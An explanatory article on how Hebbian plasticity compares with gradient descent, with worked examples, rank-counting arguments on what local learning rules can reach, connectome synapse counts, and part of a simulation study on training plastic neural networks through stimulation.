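# Hebbian plasticity, gradient descent and supervised learning in biological circuits

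## Synapses, learning rules and gradient descent

Hebbian plasticity is a change in the strength of the connection between two nerve cells that depends on how active both cells are. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed it in 1949 as a mechanism of learning in the brain. Gradient descent is the procedure that trains most artificial neural networks. A program measures the error in the network's output, calculates how a small change in each connection would affect that error, and adjusts each connection by its own amount in the direction that reduces it. The learning is supervised when the correct output is supplied for comparison. Both procedures change the strengths of connections, but a Hebbian change depends only on the activity of two cells, while a step of gradient descent depends on how each connection affects the network's final output, however many cells lie between them.

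### Neurons, firing rates and weights

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at contacts called synapses. It responds with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along its output fibre, the axon, to synapses on further neurons. Many theories of learning leave out the timing of single spikes and use only the firing rate r_i, which is roughly the number of spikes neuron i produces per second and cannot be negative. The weight w_ij is the strength of the synapse from the sending (presynaptic) neuron j to the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron i. A positive weight excites the receiving neuron and a negative weight inhibits it.

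Three neurons are enough for a picture:

```
neuron 1  excites   neuron 2     w_21 =  0.5
neuron 1  excites   neuron 3     w_31 =  0.2
neuron 2  excites   neuron 3     w_32 =  0.4
neuron 3  inhibits  neuron 1     w_13 = -0.5
```

In the simplest rate model, each neuron multiplies every incoming rate by its weight, adds up the results, and fires at that rate, or stays silent if the sum is negative. If neuron 1 also receives an input of 12 from outside, the network settles at r_1 = 10, r_2 = 5 and r_3 = 4. Neuron 3 receives 0.2 × 10 from neuron 1 and 0.4 × 5 from neuron 2, which add up to 4. It also inhibits neuron 1, reducing that neuron's input from 12 to 10.

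The same network fits in a table of numbers, the weight matrix, with one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each sending neuron:

```
         from 1   from 2   from 3
to 1       0        0       -0.5
to 2       0.5      0        0
to 3       0.2      0.4      0
```

The matrix for N neurons has N² entries, so this one has nine, of which four are in use. A cortical neuron has either excitatory or inhibitory synapses on its targets but not both, a regularity known as Dale's law (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026, *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*). Each column of the matrix therefore holds numbers of a single sign.

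### Hebb's proposal and the equations that followed

In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb wrote that when a cell A repeatedly helps to fire a cell B, "some growth process or metabolic change takes place in one or both cells" that makes A more effective at firing B. Baldi and Sadowski (2015) point out in *A Theory of Local Learning* that the book contains no equations. Other people wrote equations for the rule, and their versions differ. Baldi and Sadowski argue that the word "Hebbian" is vague because it mixes two separate ideas, that learning should depend on information available at the two neurons and that it should depend on the correlation between their activities.

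The plainest version is a product:

Δw_ij = η r_i r_j

Here Δw_ij is the change in the weight, and the learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the step size. With η = 0.002, the weight of the synapse from neuron 1 to neuron 2 in the drawing grows by 0.002 × 5 × 10 = 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. The weights of the two excitatory synapses onto neuron 3 grow by 0.08 and 0.04.

Firing rates are never negative, so this rule can strengthen an excitatory synapse but can never weaken it. A common repair subtracts a threshold θ from the postsynaptic rate:

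Δw_ij = η (r_i − θ) r_j

A neuron that fires above θ now strengthens its active inputs, and one that fires below θ weakens them. With θ = 4.5, neuron 2, which fires at 5, still strengthens its synapse from neuron 1, but only by 0.01. Neuron 3, which fires at 4, weakens both its inputs.

Baldi and Sadowski treat both equations as members of one family, α r_i r_j + β r_i + γ r_j + δ, in which the threshold rule has α = 1, γ = −θ and the other two coefficients at zero. They keep the whole family because the form of a rule depends on the numbers used to represent activity. Some models represent a silent neuron as −1 and an active one as +1. If silence is instead 0 and activity is 1, the plain product from those models becomes 4 r_i r_j − 2 r_i − 2 r_j + 1. This rule weakens a synapse when only one of its neurons is active, which seems sensible, but it also strengthens a synapse between two silent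 neurons, which Hebb's sentence does not appear to describe.

Runaway growth is a worse problem. If neuron 1 fires at a constant rate of 10 and neuron 2 follows it, so that r_2 = 10 w_21, the plain rule with η = 0.002 multiplies w_21 by 1.2 at every step. A stronger synapse makes neuron 2 fire faster, which strengthens the synapse further. After twenty steps the weight is about 38 times its initial value. A fixed threshold does not prevent this, because the same feedback continues in any neuron firing above the threshold.

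Modellers therefore add homeostatic terms, which hold weights or activity within a range. The best-known example is Oja's rule:

Δw_ij = η (r_i r_j − r_i² w_ij)

The second term reduces the weight, and does so more strongly when the neuron is more active and the weight is larger. For neuron 2 the change is η r_1² w_21 (1 − w_21²), which is positive below w_21 = 1, negative above it and zero at 1. In a neuron with many inputs, the sum of the squared incoming weights settles at 1 instead. The synapses then compete, because one can grow only if others shrink.

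All these rules are local, meaning that they use only quantities present at the synapse, and have the form Δw_ij = F(r_i, r_j, w_ij) for some function F. Baldi and Sadowski treat Hebbian learning as a special case of local learning in which the change depends on the joint activity of the two neurons. They also insist that a modeller declare which variables count as local, because this choice can determine how a rule is classified. If an error signal reaches the postsynaptic neuron, a rule that multiplies this error by presynaptic activity is local, and one could even call it Hebbian, but that definition is too broad to be useful for comparing Hebb's idea with gradient descent. In the narrower sense, a Hebbian rule is a local rule whose two factors are the activities of the two neurons, possibly with a threshold, and it does not include a signal specifying how a neuron's activity should change.

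### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

Supervised learning starts from a target. Keep the three neurons, cut the inhibitory connection from neuron 3 back to neuron 1, and hold r_1 at 10. Neuron 3 is the output. It fires at 4, and the task calls for T = 6. The loss, L, is a single number for how far off the output is, and a usual choice is half the squared error:

L = ½ (T − r_3)² = ½ × 2² = 2

Neuron 3 has two inputs. Raising w_31 by a tiny amount ε raises r_3 by 10ε, because neuron 1 fires at 10. The output is 2 short of its target, so the loss falls by 2 × 10ε, and its slope with respect to w_31 is −20. The same argument gives −10 for w_32, since r_2 = 5. The gradient is the list of all such slopes, and gradient descent moves each weight against its own slope. With η = 0.004, the two weights rise by 0.08 and 0.04, to 0.28 and 0.44. Neuron 3 then fires at 0.28 × 10 + 0.44 × 5 = 5, and the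 loss drops from 2 to 0.5.

This step, Δw_3j = η (T − r_3) r_j, is called the delta rule. It closely resembles the threshold rule, but with the sign reversed and the target in place of the threshold. It is also local if the target is available at neuron 3.

By coincidence, the plain Hebbian rule with η = 0.002 also changed these two weights by 0.08 and 0.04, the same step that gradient descent takes for a target of 6. If the target had been 2, gradient descent would have lowered both weights and brought the output down to 3. The Hebbian change would have been the same, because the rule doesn't include a target, and it would have raised the output to 5 and the loss from 2 to 4.5.

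The weight from neuron 1 to neuron 2 also affects the output. Neuron 2 is a hidden neuron, meaning it is neither the input nor the output, and it has no target of its own. Raising w_21 by ε raises r_2 by 10ε, which raises r_3 by 0.4 × 10ε = 4ε, which lowers the loss (for a target of 6) by 8ε, so the slope is −8. Backpropagation finds such slopes efficiently by working through this chain in reverse. It starts with the error at the output, 2, and multiplies it by the weight that leads there, 0.4, to give neuron 2 an error of 0.8. Multiplying this by the presynaptic rate, 10, gives 8, the magnitude of the slope. (In general each neuron also contributes a factor for how steeply its rate responds to its input, which is 1 here.) In a network with many layers, the method repeats this from the last layer to the first, and one backward sweep yields the slope for every weight.

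A computer can do the sweep easily, but a synapse between neurons 1 and 2 would need the error at a third neuron and the strength of another synapse. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, find that direct ways of calculating the gradient are non-local even for the simplest networks and losses. Montanari and colleagues add that backpropagation requires repeated forward and backward passes with synchronized updates, and they see little resemblance between this process and learning in living tissue.

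However, a synapse need not follow the gradient exactly. Bredenberg and Savin state the minimum condition, which is that small weight changes lower the loss if the sum of each weight's change multiplied by its slope is negative. In the example, the three excitatory weights w_21, w_31 and w_32 have slopes of −8, −20 and −10 for a target of 6, and their plain Hebbian changes are proportional to 50, 40 and 20. The sum is −1,400, so the Hebbian step lowers the loss, although it makes the largest change to the weight with the shallowest slope. For a target of 2, every slope changes sign, so the sum is +1,400 and the same step raises the loss.

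Supervised learning by gradient descent requires a loss and a source of targets, and neither is easy to identify in a brain. Bredenberg and Savin note that animals comparatively rarely have an external teacher, and that an internal one can supply only certain kinds of information, such as movement errors. They also show that infinitely many losses can share the same optimal weights, so finding a circuit at the minimum of a loss would not prove that its synapses had been minimising that loss. The gradient is best used as a standard of comparison. For a given task, it gives the direction in which a small change in the weights reduces the error fastest.

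### How many synapses there are

The example had three neurons and three adjustable excitatory weights. In real nervous systems, synapses far outnumber neurons. Researchers can now count both in a connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses between them made with electron microscopy. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* dates the first connectome, of a nematode worm with 302 neurons, to 1986. The worm has about 10,000 synapses, or about 33 per neuron.

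Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that the largest wiring map by number of neurons, published in *Cell* in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), lists 166,691 neurons and 312 million postsynaptic sites. The team could trace both ends to a known neuron for 40.1% of the synaptic connections, which gives the 125 million connections that Januszewski and Jain cite. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) covers the brain of a female fly, without the nerve cord. It lists 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them, out of about 130 million that the team's software detected.

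In mammals, maps of neural wiring still cover only pieces of the brain. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) imaged about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's cortex and found 524 million synapses. They divided the volume into two parts, the larger of which contains 337 million synapses and 84,035 separately segmented neurons.

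Nobody has mapped a whole human brain, so its neuron and synapse counts are estimates. Gawrylewski gives upward of 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses in *The brain, solved*. The neuron figure is well known but uncertain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion.

| Nervous system | Neurons (N) | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | N² |
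|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord (Berg and colleagues) | 166,691 | 125 million traced at both ends; 312 million detected | 750 to 1,870 | 28 billion |
| Female fly, brain (Dorkenwald and colleagues) | 139,255 | 54.5 million traced at both ends; 130 million detected | 390 to 930 | 19 billion |
| Mouse visual cortex, larger part (Bae and colleagues) | 84,035 | 337 million | 4,000 | 7 billion |
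| Human brain (Gawrylewski; Goriely) | 61 to 99 billion | about 100 trillion | 1,000 to 1,600 | about 10²² |

The mouse figure is the roughest of the measured ones, because the edges of the block cut through axons and dendrites (the branches that receive most of a neuron's input), and many synapses belong to cells whose bodies lie outside it. Single cells that Bae and colleagues corrected by hand had counts of a similar order of magnitude. One had 1,412 output synapses inside the block, and the longest excitatory axon had 2,483. The human average also combines neurons that differ widely. According to the figures in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only 16 billion of the neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, so the whole-brain average is a poor estimate for a cortical cell.

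For learning, it also matters that two neurons often share several synapses, because the weight w_ij lumps them together. One pair in the female fly shares more than 2,400. Berg and colleagues count 25.6 million connected pairs in the male fly, about 154 per neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues count 2.7 million in the female fly, about 20 per neuron, but they exclude pairs with fewer than five synapses to keep out detection errors.

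Neural wiring is sparse. In the male fly, roughly one in a thousand of the possible ordered pairs of neurons is connected, and a human brain would need tens of millions of times more synapses than it has for every neuron to contact every other. The number of synapses is therefore far below N², where N is the number of neurons, but flies and mammals still have hundreds or thousands of synapses per neuron. Even the strictest count of connected pairs in the fly gives about twenty weights per neuron.

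The gradient contains a separate number for each weight, but a network of N neurons has only N firing rates at any moment. What can a brain learn if its synapses receive only the activity of its neurons?

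## Why N neurons cannot set N² synapses independently

*Task learning through stimulation-induced plasticity in neural networks* (Borra, Cocco and Monasson, 2024) considers how an experimenter might train a network by stimulating its neurons. The experimenter controls at most N firing rates, but up to N² synapses change in response, so the changes are "highly inter-dependent". In a network of 100 neurons, for example, at most 100 firing rates determine up to 10,000 synaptic changes.

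The count holds for every local rule of the form Δw_ij = F(r_i, r_j, w_ij). Weight space has one dimension per synapse, so a single point describes all the weights. If the current weights are fixed and the N rates take all their possible values, the resulting weight changes form a curved surface of at most N dimensions. Nearly every direction in the N²-dimensional space lies off that surface. Counting dimensions does not show which directions these are, or whether a series of steps can reach weights that one step cannot. For Hebbian rules, both questions can be answered with a little algebra.

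### A single step

A Hebbian rule has the form

Δw_ij = η u_i v_j

where u_i is a number belonging to the receiving neuron (the postsynaptic factor) and v_j a number belonging to the sending neuron (the presynaptic factor). In the plain rule both are firing rates. In the threshold rule u_i is r_i − θ. Suppose that two input neurons, 1 and 2, each have a synapse on two output neurons, A and B. With η = 1 and the factors shown in brackets, the four weights change by these amounts:

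```
               from 1 (v = 3)    from 2 (v = 1)
to A (u = 2)          6                 2
to B (u = 4)         12                 4
```

The lower row is twice the upper row. A column of numbers times a row of numbers always gives a matrix whose rows are multiples of one another. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such products that add up to it, so a Hebbian step has rank 1. For the four synapses this means

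Δw_A1 Δw_B2 = Δw_A2 Δw_B1

because both sides equal η² u_A u_B v_1 v_2. In a larger network the equation holds for any two senders and any two receivers.

Suppose an animal has to answer one sound with one movement and a second sound with another. The synapses 1→A and 2→B should each grow by 1, while 1→B and 2→A should stay as they are. The left side of the equation would be 1 and the right side 0, so no choice of firing rates produces this change in one step. We can measure how close a step comes by its alignment with the wanted change, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions in weight space. Alignment is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The best available step has an alignment of 0.71. Strengthening 1→A alone achieves this, and so does strengthening all four synapses equally.

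Two steps are enough. Under the plain rule, 1 and A fire together while 2 and B stay silent, and then 2 and B fire while 1 and A stay silent. Under the threshold rule, an active input weakens its synapse on a silent output, so B must fire exactly at θ during the first step and A must fire exactly at θ during the second.

Borra and colleagues work through a similar case in a circuit of four neurons that computes a logical AND, responding only when both inputs are active. Three of its synapses share one postsynaptic factor, so within a step their Hebbian changes can differ only in proportion to their presynaptic factors.

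### What many steps add up to

The example of sounds and movements generalises to any layer whose input neurons are distinct from its output neurons. Firing one input at a time changes one column of the weight matrix at a time. Under the threshold rule, each output neuron's rate can be above or below θ while that input fires, so the weight between them can go up or down. Enough repetitions can produce any weight matrix. The rank limit therefore only slows learning in such a layer, provided that something other than the layer's own weights drives the output neurons to the right rates.

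A recurrent network, in which neurons send signals back to one another, is more restricted, because each neuron's firing rate is both the postsynaptic factor for its incoming synapses and the presynaptic factor for its outgoing ones. Even if every neuron has a synapse on every other and on itself, and an outside input can impose any set of non-negative rates, the plain rule changes w_ij and w_ji by the same amount, η r_i r_j, at every step. The total change after any number of steps is therefore a symmetric matrix.

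The total also has no negative eigenvalue. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A symmetric matrix M has no negative eigenvalues if the sum of x_i M_ij x_j over all i and j is never negative for any numbers x_i. Each plain step adds η (x_1 r_1 + x_2 r_2 + …)² to that sum, and since squares are never negative, the sum can't be negative after any number of steps.

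The threshold adds some freedom. Its step is

Δw_ij = η (r_i r_j − θ r_j)

and the question is how many dimensions the linear span of all such steps has, meaning everything obtainable by adding and subtracting multiples of them. Doubling every rate multiplies r_i r_j by four and θ r_j by two. A suitable combination of the step at the original rates and the step at doubled rates therefore isolates either term.

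Between them, the products r_i r_j span all symmetric matrices: firing neuron i alone gives a diagonal entry, and firing i and j together gives the pair of entries between them once the diagonal ones are subtracted. Symmetric matrices have N(N + 1)/2 free entries. The term θ r_j does not depend on the receiving neuron, so it yields the matrices whose columns are constant, with one free number per column. These two families overlap only where all columns share the same constant, which is one dimension. The span therefore has

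N(N + 1)/2 + N − 1 = (N² + 3N − 2)/2

dimensions, and subtracting this from N² leaves (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 out of reach.

| Neurons | Possible weights | Span, plain rule | Span, threshold rule | Out of reach with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 55 | 64 | 36 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,050 | 5,149 | 4,851 |

With three neurons a single direction is missing, and it has a simple form. Compare the two synapses that join neurons i and j. In one threshold step the difference between their changes is

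Δw_ij − Δw_ji = ηθ (r_i − r_j)

since the products r_i r_j cancel. The synapse onto the faster neuron gains on its partner. Go round the loop 1→2→3→1 and add up these differences: (r_2 − r_1) + (r_3 − r_2) + (r_1 − r_3) is zero. In every step, then, the three synapses of the loop change by the same total as the three synapses of the reverse loop.

The earlier three-neuron example, with rates 10, 5 and 4 and θ = 4.5, illustrates this. Leaving out η, the changes along the loop 1→2→3→1 are 5, −2.5 and 22, and those along the reverse loop, 1→3→2→1, are −5, 2 and 27.5. Both total 24.5. No choice of rates or number of steps can strengthen each forward synapse by 1 while weakening each reverse synapse by 1, because the totals would then be 3 and −3 rather than equal.

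*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), a mathematical paper on ranking from pairwise comparisons, proves the converse. If a set of pairwise differences adds up to zero round every triangle, it comes from one score per item, here one number per neuron. The triangle condition is therefore the only constraint. For larger networks, it is enough to check the triangles that contain neuron 1. There are (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 of them, one for each pair of other neurons, which matches the shortfall above.

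A span includes combinations that subtract Hebbian steps, but a synapse cannot run a step backwards. This matters a good deal for the plain rule, under which no synapse can weaken. For the threshold rule, it makes no difference to synapses between different neurons. Firing i and j together at a rate above θ strengthens both synapses between them and weakens all their other outgoing synapses equally. Firing j alone weakens all of j's outgoing synapses equally, and firing the whole network at one rate above θ strengthens every synapse equally. Added in the right proportions, these steps produce every combination of changes that satisfies the loop condition.

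Real networks are sparse, which relaxes the condition. It compares a synapse with its reverse, so it applies only to reciprocally connected pairs of neurons. In a network without such pairs, including any feedforward network, the threshold rule's span covers all existing synapses. Where reciprocal connections do exist, checking triangles may not be enough. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* gives an example with six items in which every triangle is consistent but a ring through all six is not. In general, the number of missing directions is the number of reciprocally connected pairs, minus N, plus the number of separate groups those connections form, counting each unconnected neuron as its own group. The figure of "about half of weight space" is therefore the worst case, in which every neuron contacts every other.

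### Spike timing, learning rates and existing weights

The counting argument assumes a plasticity rule that depends only on firing rates. In Hebb's own statement, cell A helps to fire cell B. *Dendritic and Axonal Propagation Delays Determine Emergent Structures of Neuronal Networks* points out that early computational studies replaced this causal relation with a correlation, which made the changes of reciprocal synapses symmetric. Experiments later found that the order of spikes matters. In the usual form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the presynaptic neuron fires shortly before the postsynaptic one and weakens if it fires shortly after, and the effect fades exponentially as the interval grows. *Self-Organization of Microcircuits in Networks of Spiking Neurons with Plastic Synapses* shows that the average change then depends on the covariance of the two spike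 trains, which measures how their spikes vary together at each time lag. Each pair of neurons has its own covariance, so the synaptic changes can depend on far more than N numbers.

Suppose that strengthening and weakening are equally large and fade equally fast. A spike in neuron 1 just before one in neuron 2 then raises w_21 and lowers w_12 by the same amount. This rule can strengthen the loop 1→2→3→1 and weaken its reverse if 1 fires before 2 on one occasion, 2 before 3 on another, and 3 before 1 on a third. But it cannot strengthen both synapses between a pair of neurons. Its updates span the N(N − 1)/2-dimensional space of antisymmetric matrices, which plain Hebbian learning cannot produce. If strengthening and weakening differ in size, the updates span all possible changes to the synapses between different neurons.

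A network that can reach a set of weights will not necessarily do so unaided. Babadi and Abbott (2013), in *Pairwise Analysis Can Account for Network Structures Arising from Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity*, simulated recurrent networks of spiking neurons and found that the balanced rule removed loops, leaving fewer of every length they counted than in a shuffled copy of the network. Of two reciprocal synapses, the stronger one drove more spikes in the order that favoured it, so it grew further and suppressed its partner. When strengthening dominated, the rule created loops. The changes also remained interdependent across the network, as a neuron that gained strong incoming synapses lost about as many strong outgoing ones.

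One timing rule can produce both symmetric and asymmetric changes. In *Dual Coding with STDP in a Spiking Recurrent Neural Network Model*, Bush, Philippides and colleagues (2010) modeled the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They obtained symmetric connections between neurons that fired at the same phase of a background rhythm and asymmetric connections between neurons that fired at successive phases. But at some synapses, the order of spikes does not matter. *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* cites symmetric timing rules in area CA3 of the rodent hippocampus and nearly symmetric ones in the motor cortex of primates. A rule that depends only on the length of the interval between spikes treats w_ij and w_ji alike, so it cannot change the weights along the loop directions.

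Unequal learning rates do not remove this limit. In *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025), each connection of an artificial network has its own learnable rate α_ij, so the Hebbian change is α_ij r_i r_j. The matrix of these changes can have full rank, but dividing each change by its α_ij restores the column times the row, and every equation above holds for the divided changes. The rates alter the directions of the span but not its number of dimensions. The loop remains impossible as long as all the rates are positive. If 10,000 connections in such a network receive 10,000 unrelated changes, the variety comes from the earlier training that set the α_ij.

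The plasticity rule of Borra and colleagues lies between these cases. Its threshold and learning rate depend on whether the presynaptic neuron is excitatory or inhibitory. The two thresholds produce two different columns of postsynaptic factors, so the Hebbian part of one step can have rank 2.

Their rule also contains homeostatic terms that depend on the weight itself, and these can change the count. Oja's rule, for example, subtracts η r_i² w_ij from the Hebbian product. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 fire at rates 1 and 2, the two synapses between them have weight 1, and all other weights are zero. The subtraction lowers w_21 by 4η but w_12 by only η. The products r_i r_j cancel as before, so the forward loop loses 3η relative to the reverse loop, a change that the threshold rule cannot make. However, this change can't be chosen freely, because the extra term only shrinks existing weights, and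 it shrinks all the weights in a row by the same proportion.

Some weight-dependent rules still produce rank-1 updates. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) extends Oja's rule to several receiving neurons by weakening each synapse in proportion to the receiving neuron's activity times a sum over all the synapses that the sending neuron makes. Growth and decay are both proportional to the receiving neuron's activity, so the update is a column of receiving neurons' activities times a row that contains each sending neuron's activity minus its sum.

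### The gradient is a column times a row too

It is tempting to conclude that gradient descent is better because it computes N² slopes while a Hebbian rule has N rates. For a single training example this is wrong. The slopes are as interdependent as the Hebbian changes, and in the same way. Baldi and Sadowski set the common rules side by side, and in the notation used here their comparison looks like this:

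| Rule | Postsynaptic factor | Presynaptic factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Hebb | r_i | r_j |
| Perceptron rule | T_i − r_i | r_j |
| Delta rule | (T_i − r_i) × steepness of neuron i's response | r_j |
| Backpropagation | error carried back to neuron i | r_j |

(The perceptron rule is an early method for training a single layer. Of the rules that Baldi and Sadowski compare, only Oja's does not fit the pattern.) Every row has the same entry in the right-hand column. Backpropagation gives each neuron one error, and each of the neuron's synapses multiplies that error by the activity of its own input. For one example, N errors and N firing rates fully determine the gradient.

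For a hidden neuron, such as neuron 2 in the earlier example, that error comes from elsewhere in the network. Bredenberg and Savin call the rest of the slope approximately Hebbian because it depends only on what is present at the synapse. If a hidden neuron received its error as a single number, it could pass that number to all its synapses.

A small layer shows how much depends on that number. Let inputs 1 and 2 fire at 1 and 2, let outputs A and B fire at 3 and 1, and let both outputs have a target of 2. The errors are −1 for A and +1 for B. With η = 1, the two rules change the weights as follows:

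```
            gradient descent         plain Hebb
            from 1    from 2      from 1    from 2
to A          -1        -2           3         6
to B           1         2           1         2
```

Both matrices have rank 1 and the same row of presynaptic factors. That row cancels when we compute their alignment, so the alignment is the cosine of the angle between the errors (−1, 1) and the activities (3, 1), which is −0.45. The Hebbian step increases the loss because A is already too active and the rule makes it more active. For any layer and any single example, the alignment of a plain Hebbian step with steepest descent equals the cosine between the neurons' activities and their errors, regardless of the number of synapses.

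In special cases, the list of error signals nearly matches the list of activities. *Hebbian and Gradient-based Plasticity Enables Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs* (2023) describes an artificial network that generates its own loss, and shows that each last-layer neuron's error signal equals its activity times a fixed non-negative number. Gradient-based plasticity in that layer is therefore Hebbian, up to one scaling factor per neuron. This would not hold for an external loss whose targets were unrelated to current activity.

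Training normally uses many examples. The gradient of the total loss is a sum of one column-times-row product per example, so with P examples its rank can be as high as P, up to the limit set by the size of the matrix. The same is true of the sum of P Hebbian steps, so rank does not distinguish the two rules. *Hebbian-Descent* (2019) describes Hebb's rule, with targets as the output patterns, as accumulating products of input and output patterns. The update for squared error is instead the difference between two such products, one with the target as its postsynaptic factor and one with the actual output. This difference vanishes when the outputs are right, whereas the Hebbian sum keeps growing.

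The original count applies fully to one kind of loss, defined by Borra and colleagues, which measures how far the weights are from a fixed target matrix. If the loss is half the sum of squared differences, the slope for w_ij is the current weight minus its own target. The targets need not be related to each other, so this gradient can have full rank even without training examples, and a Hebbian rule must approximate N² unrelated numbers with products of rates.

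### How close one step can come

To see how poor that approximation is, let the gradient be an N×N matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Its length in weight space, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about N. If both factors of the step are free to take any values, the best column and row pick out the strongest pattern in the random matrix, which has strength of about 2√N. Dividing by the length gives a best alignment of

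2√N / N = 2/√N

or 0.20 for 100 neurons. Plain Hebbian learning in a recurrent network has to use the same list of numbers for column and row. The step is symmetric, so it can match only the average of each gradient entry and its mirror image. Averaging two independent numbers halves the variance, the largest eigenvalue of the averaged matrix is about √(2N), and the best alignment falls to √(2/N), or 0.14.

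Even this estimate is too high, because the list consists of firing rates, which cannot be negative. For large random matrices, Montanari and Richard (2014) showed in *Non-negative Principal Component Analysis* that the maximum for non-negative lists is √2, on the scale where the unrestricted maximum is 2. With this restriction, the best alignment for plain Hebb is 1/√N.

| Restriction on the step | Best alignment | 100 neurons | 10,000 neurons |
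|---|---|---|---|
| Separate factors, any sign | 2/√N | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Separate factors, presynaptic factor not negative | about 1.7/√N | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| One list for both factors, any sign | √(2/N) | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| One list for both factors, not negative | 1/√N | 0.10 | 0.010 |

For a small step of a given length, the drop in the loss is proportional to the alignment. In a network of 100 neurons, the best possible Hebbian step reduces the loss a tenth as much as a gradient descent step of the same length.

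It would also have to find that step, and finding the best non-negative list is computationally intractable in general, although Montanari and Richard give an efficient method that comes close for random matrices. An obvious shortcut is to take the best unrestricted list and set its negative entries to zero. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2020), in *Average-Case Integrality Gap for Non-Negative Principal Component Analysis*, estimate that this achieves half the unrestricted maximum, an alignment of about 0.07 for 100 neurons. Rates unrelated to the gradient typically give an alignment of about 1/N in size, here 0.01, and are as likely to raise the loss as to lower it.

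Repeating well-chosen updates helps considerably. If the column and row factors are separate and can take either sign, the ten best column-times-row products together reach an alignment of about 0.56 with a random 100×100 gradient, and a hundred products match it exactly. Borra and colleagues add that the ratio of N controls to N² synapses falls as a network grows, but for many tasks the number of weight settings that solve the task grows too. A network that needs only one of many solutions does not have to follow the direction of steepest descent.

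Gradients in actual learning problems are also far from random. The gradient for one example has rank 1, so a step with the right postsynaptic factors matches it perfectly in a layer of any size. The average gradient over many examples can also have rank 1. *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) analyses a linear network with a hidden layer and a single output neuron, assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Averaged over all possible inputs, the gradient for the hidden layer is still one column times one row. The column lists the hidden neurons' weights onto the output, and the row lists the remaining error in how the whole network responds to each input.

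More output neurons raise the limit only gradually. In a linear network with K outputs, each hidden neuron's error is a weighted sum of K output errors, so the hidden-layer gradient has rank at most K, however many neurons the layer has. Non-negative firing rates can concentrate the gradient further because they give input patterns a shared positive average. If the errors on different examples also tend to point in the same direction, the product of the average error and the average input makes up much of the gradient summed over examples.

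None of this helps a neuron whose postsynaptic factor is its own firing rate. In the three-neuron example, the plain Hebbian step's alignment with steepest descent was 0.88 when the target was 6 and −0.88 when it was 2. The neurons would have needed a signal that depended on the target to get the sign right.

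## Training a plastic network through stimulation

Hebbian synapses receive no signal about the target, but an experimenter who controls the neurons' activity can still train them by choosing activity whose Hebbian effect lowers the loss. Borra and colleagues tested this in simulation. A computer outside the network stimulates every neuron, the stimulation determines the firing rates, and the rates change the synapses through a plasticity rule that the computer cannot alter.

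The work comes from research on computing with living neurons, and the European Union funded it through the NEU-ChiP project. Most such research uses reservoir computing, which leaves the connections between neurons as they are and trains only the software that reads their activity. Borra and colleagues wanted to train the connections themselves.

### The network and its plasticity rule

In the model, each firing rate settles at

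r_i = Φ(Σ_j w_ij r_j + f_i)

The sum is the input from other neurons. The term f_i is the outside stimulation, which can excite or inhibit, and Φ is a smooth curve that turns the total input into a rate between zero and a maximum, r_max. Four fifths of the neurons are excitatory and the rest inhibitory. The weights change much more slowly than the rates:

τ_s dw_ij/dt = η (r_i − θ) r_j − β₁ |w_ij| (r_i² − θ₀²) − β₂ sign(w_ij) h(|w_ij| − w_max)

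The constant τ_s sets how fast the weights change. The first term on the right is the threshold rule, whose η and θ depend on whether the sending neuron is excitatory or inhibitory.

The second term pulls the receiving neuron's activity towards a baseline θ₀. When the neuron fires above the baseline, this term lowers all its incoming weights in proportion to their size, so excitatory synapses weaken and inhibitory synapses, whose weights are negative, strengthen. When the neuron fires below the baseline, the opposite happens.

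The last term is a soft limit on the size of a weight. The function h(x) equals x² when x is positive and zero otherwise, so the term has no effect until the size of a weight exceeds w_max, and then it pushes the weight back. A weight also cannot change sign, so an excitatory weight that falls to zero stops there.

The sign of η determines whether joint activity strengthens or weakens inhibitory synapses. In their first task, Borra and colleagues set η to 1 for excitatory synapses and −1.2 for inhibitory ones, so joint activity strengthened both. In the second task, they set η to 1 for both, so joint activity strengthened excitatory synapses but weakened inhibitory ones.

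### The training cycle

Training repeats three steps, beginning with an estimate of the current weights. The computer cannot read these directly, so it stimulates the neurons briefly in random patterns and records their rates. Each recording gives one equation per neuron:

Σ_j w_ij r_j = Φ⁻¹(r_i) − f_i

Only the weights are unknown. A neuron with 100 possible inputs has 100 weights, so 100 different probes are enough to find them. The computer does this once, before training. In later cycles it uses only about ten probes and, among the weights that fit the new recordings, chooses those closest to its previous estimate. The probes must be short enough not to change the synapses, which is feasible because the neurons settle within tens of milliseconds, while plasticity takes seconds to minutes.

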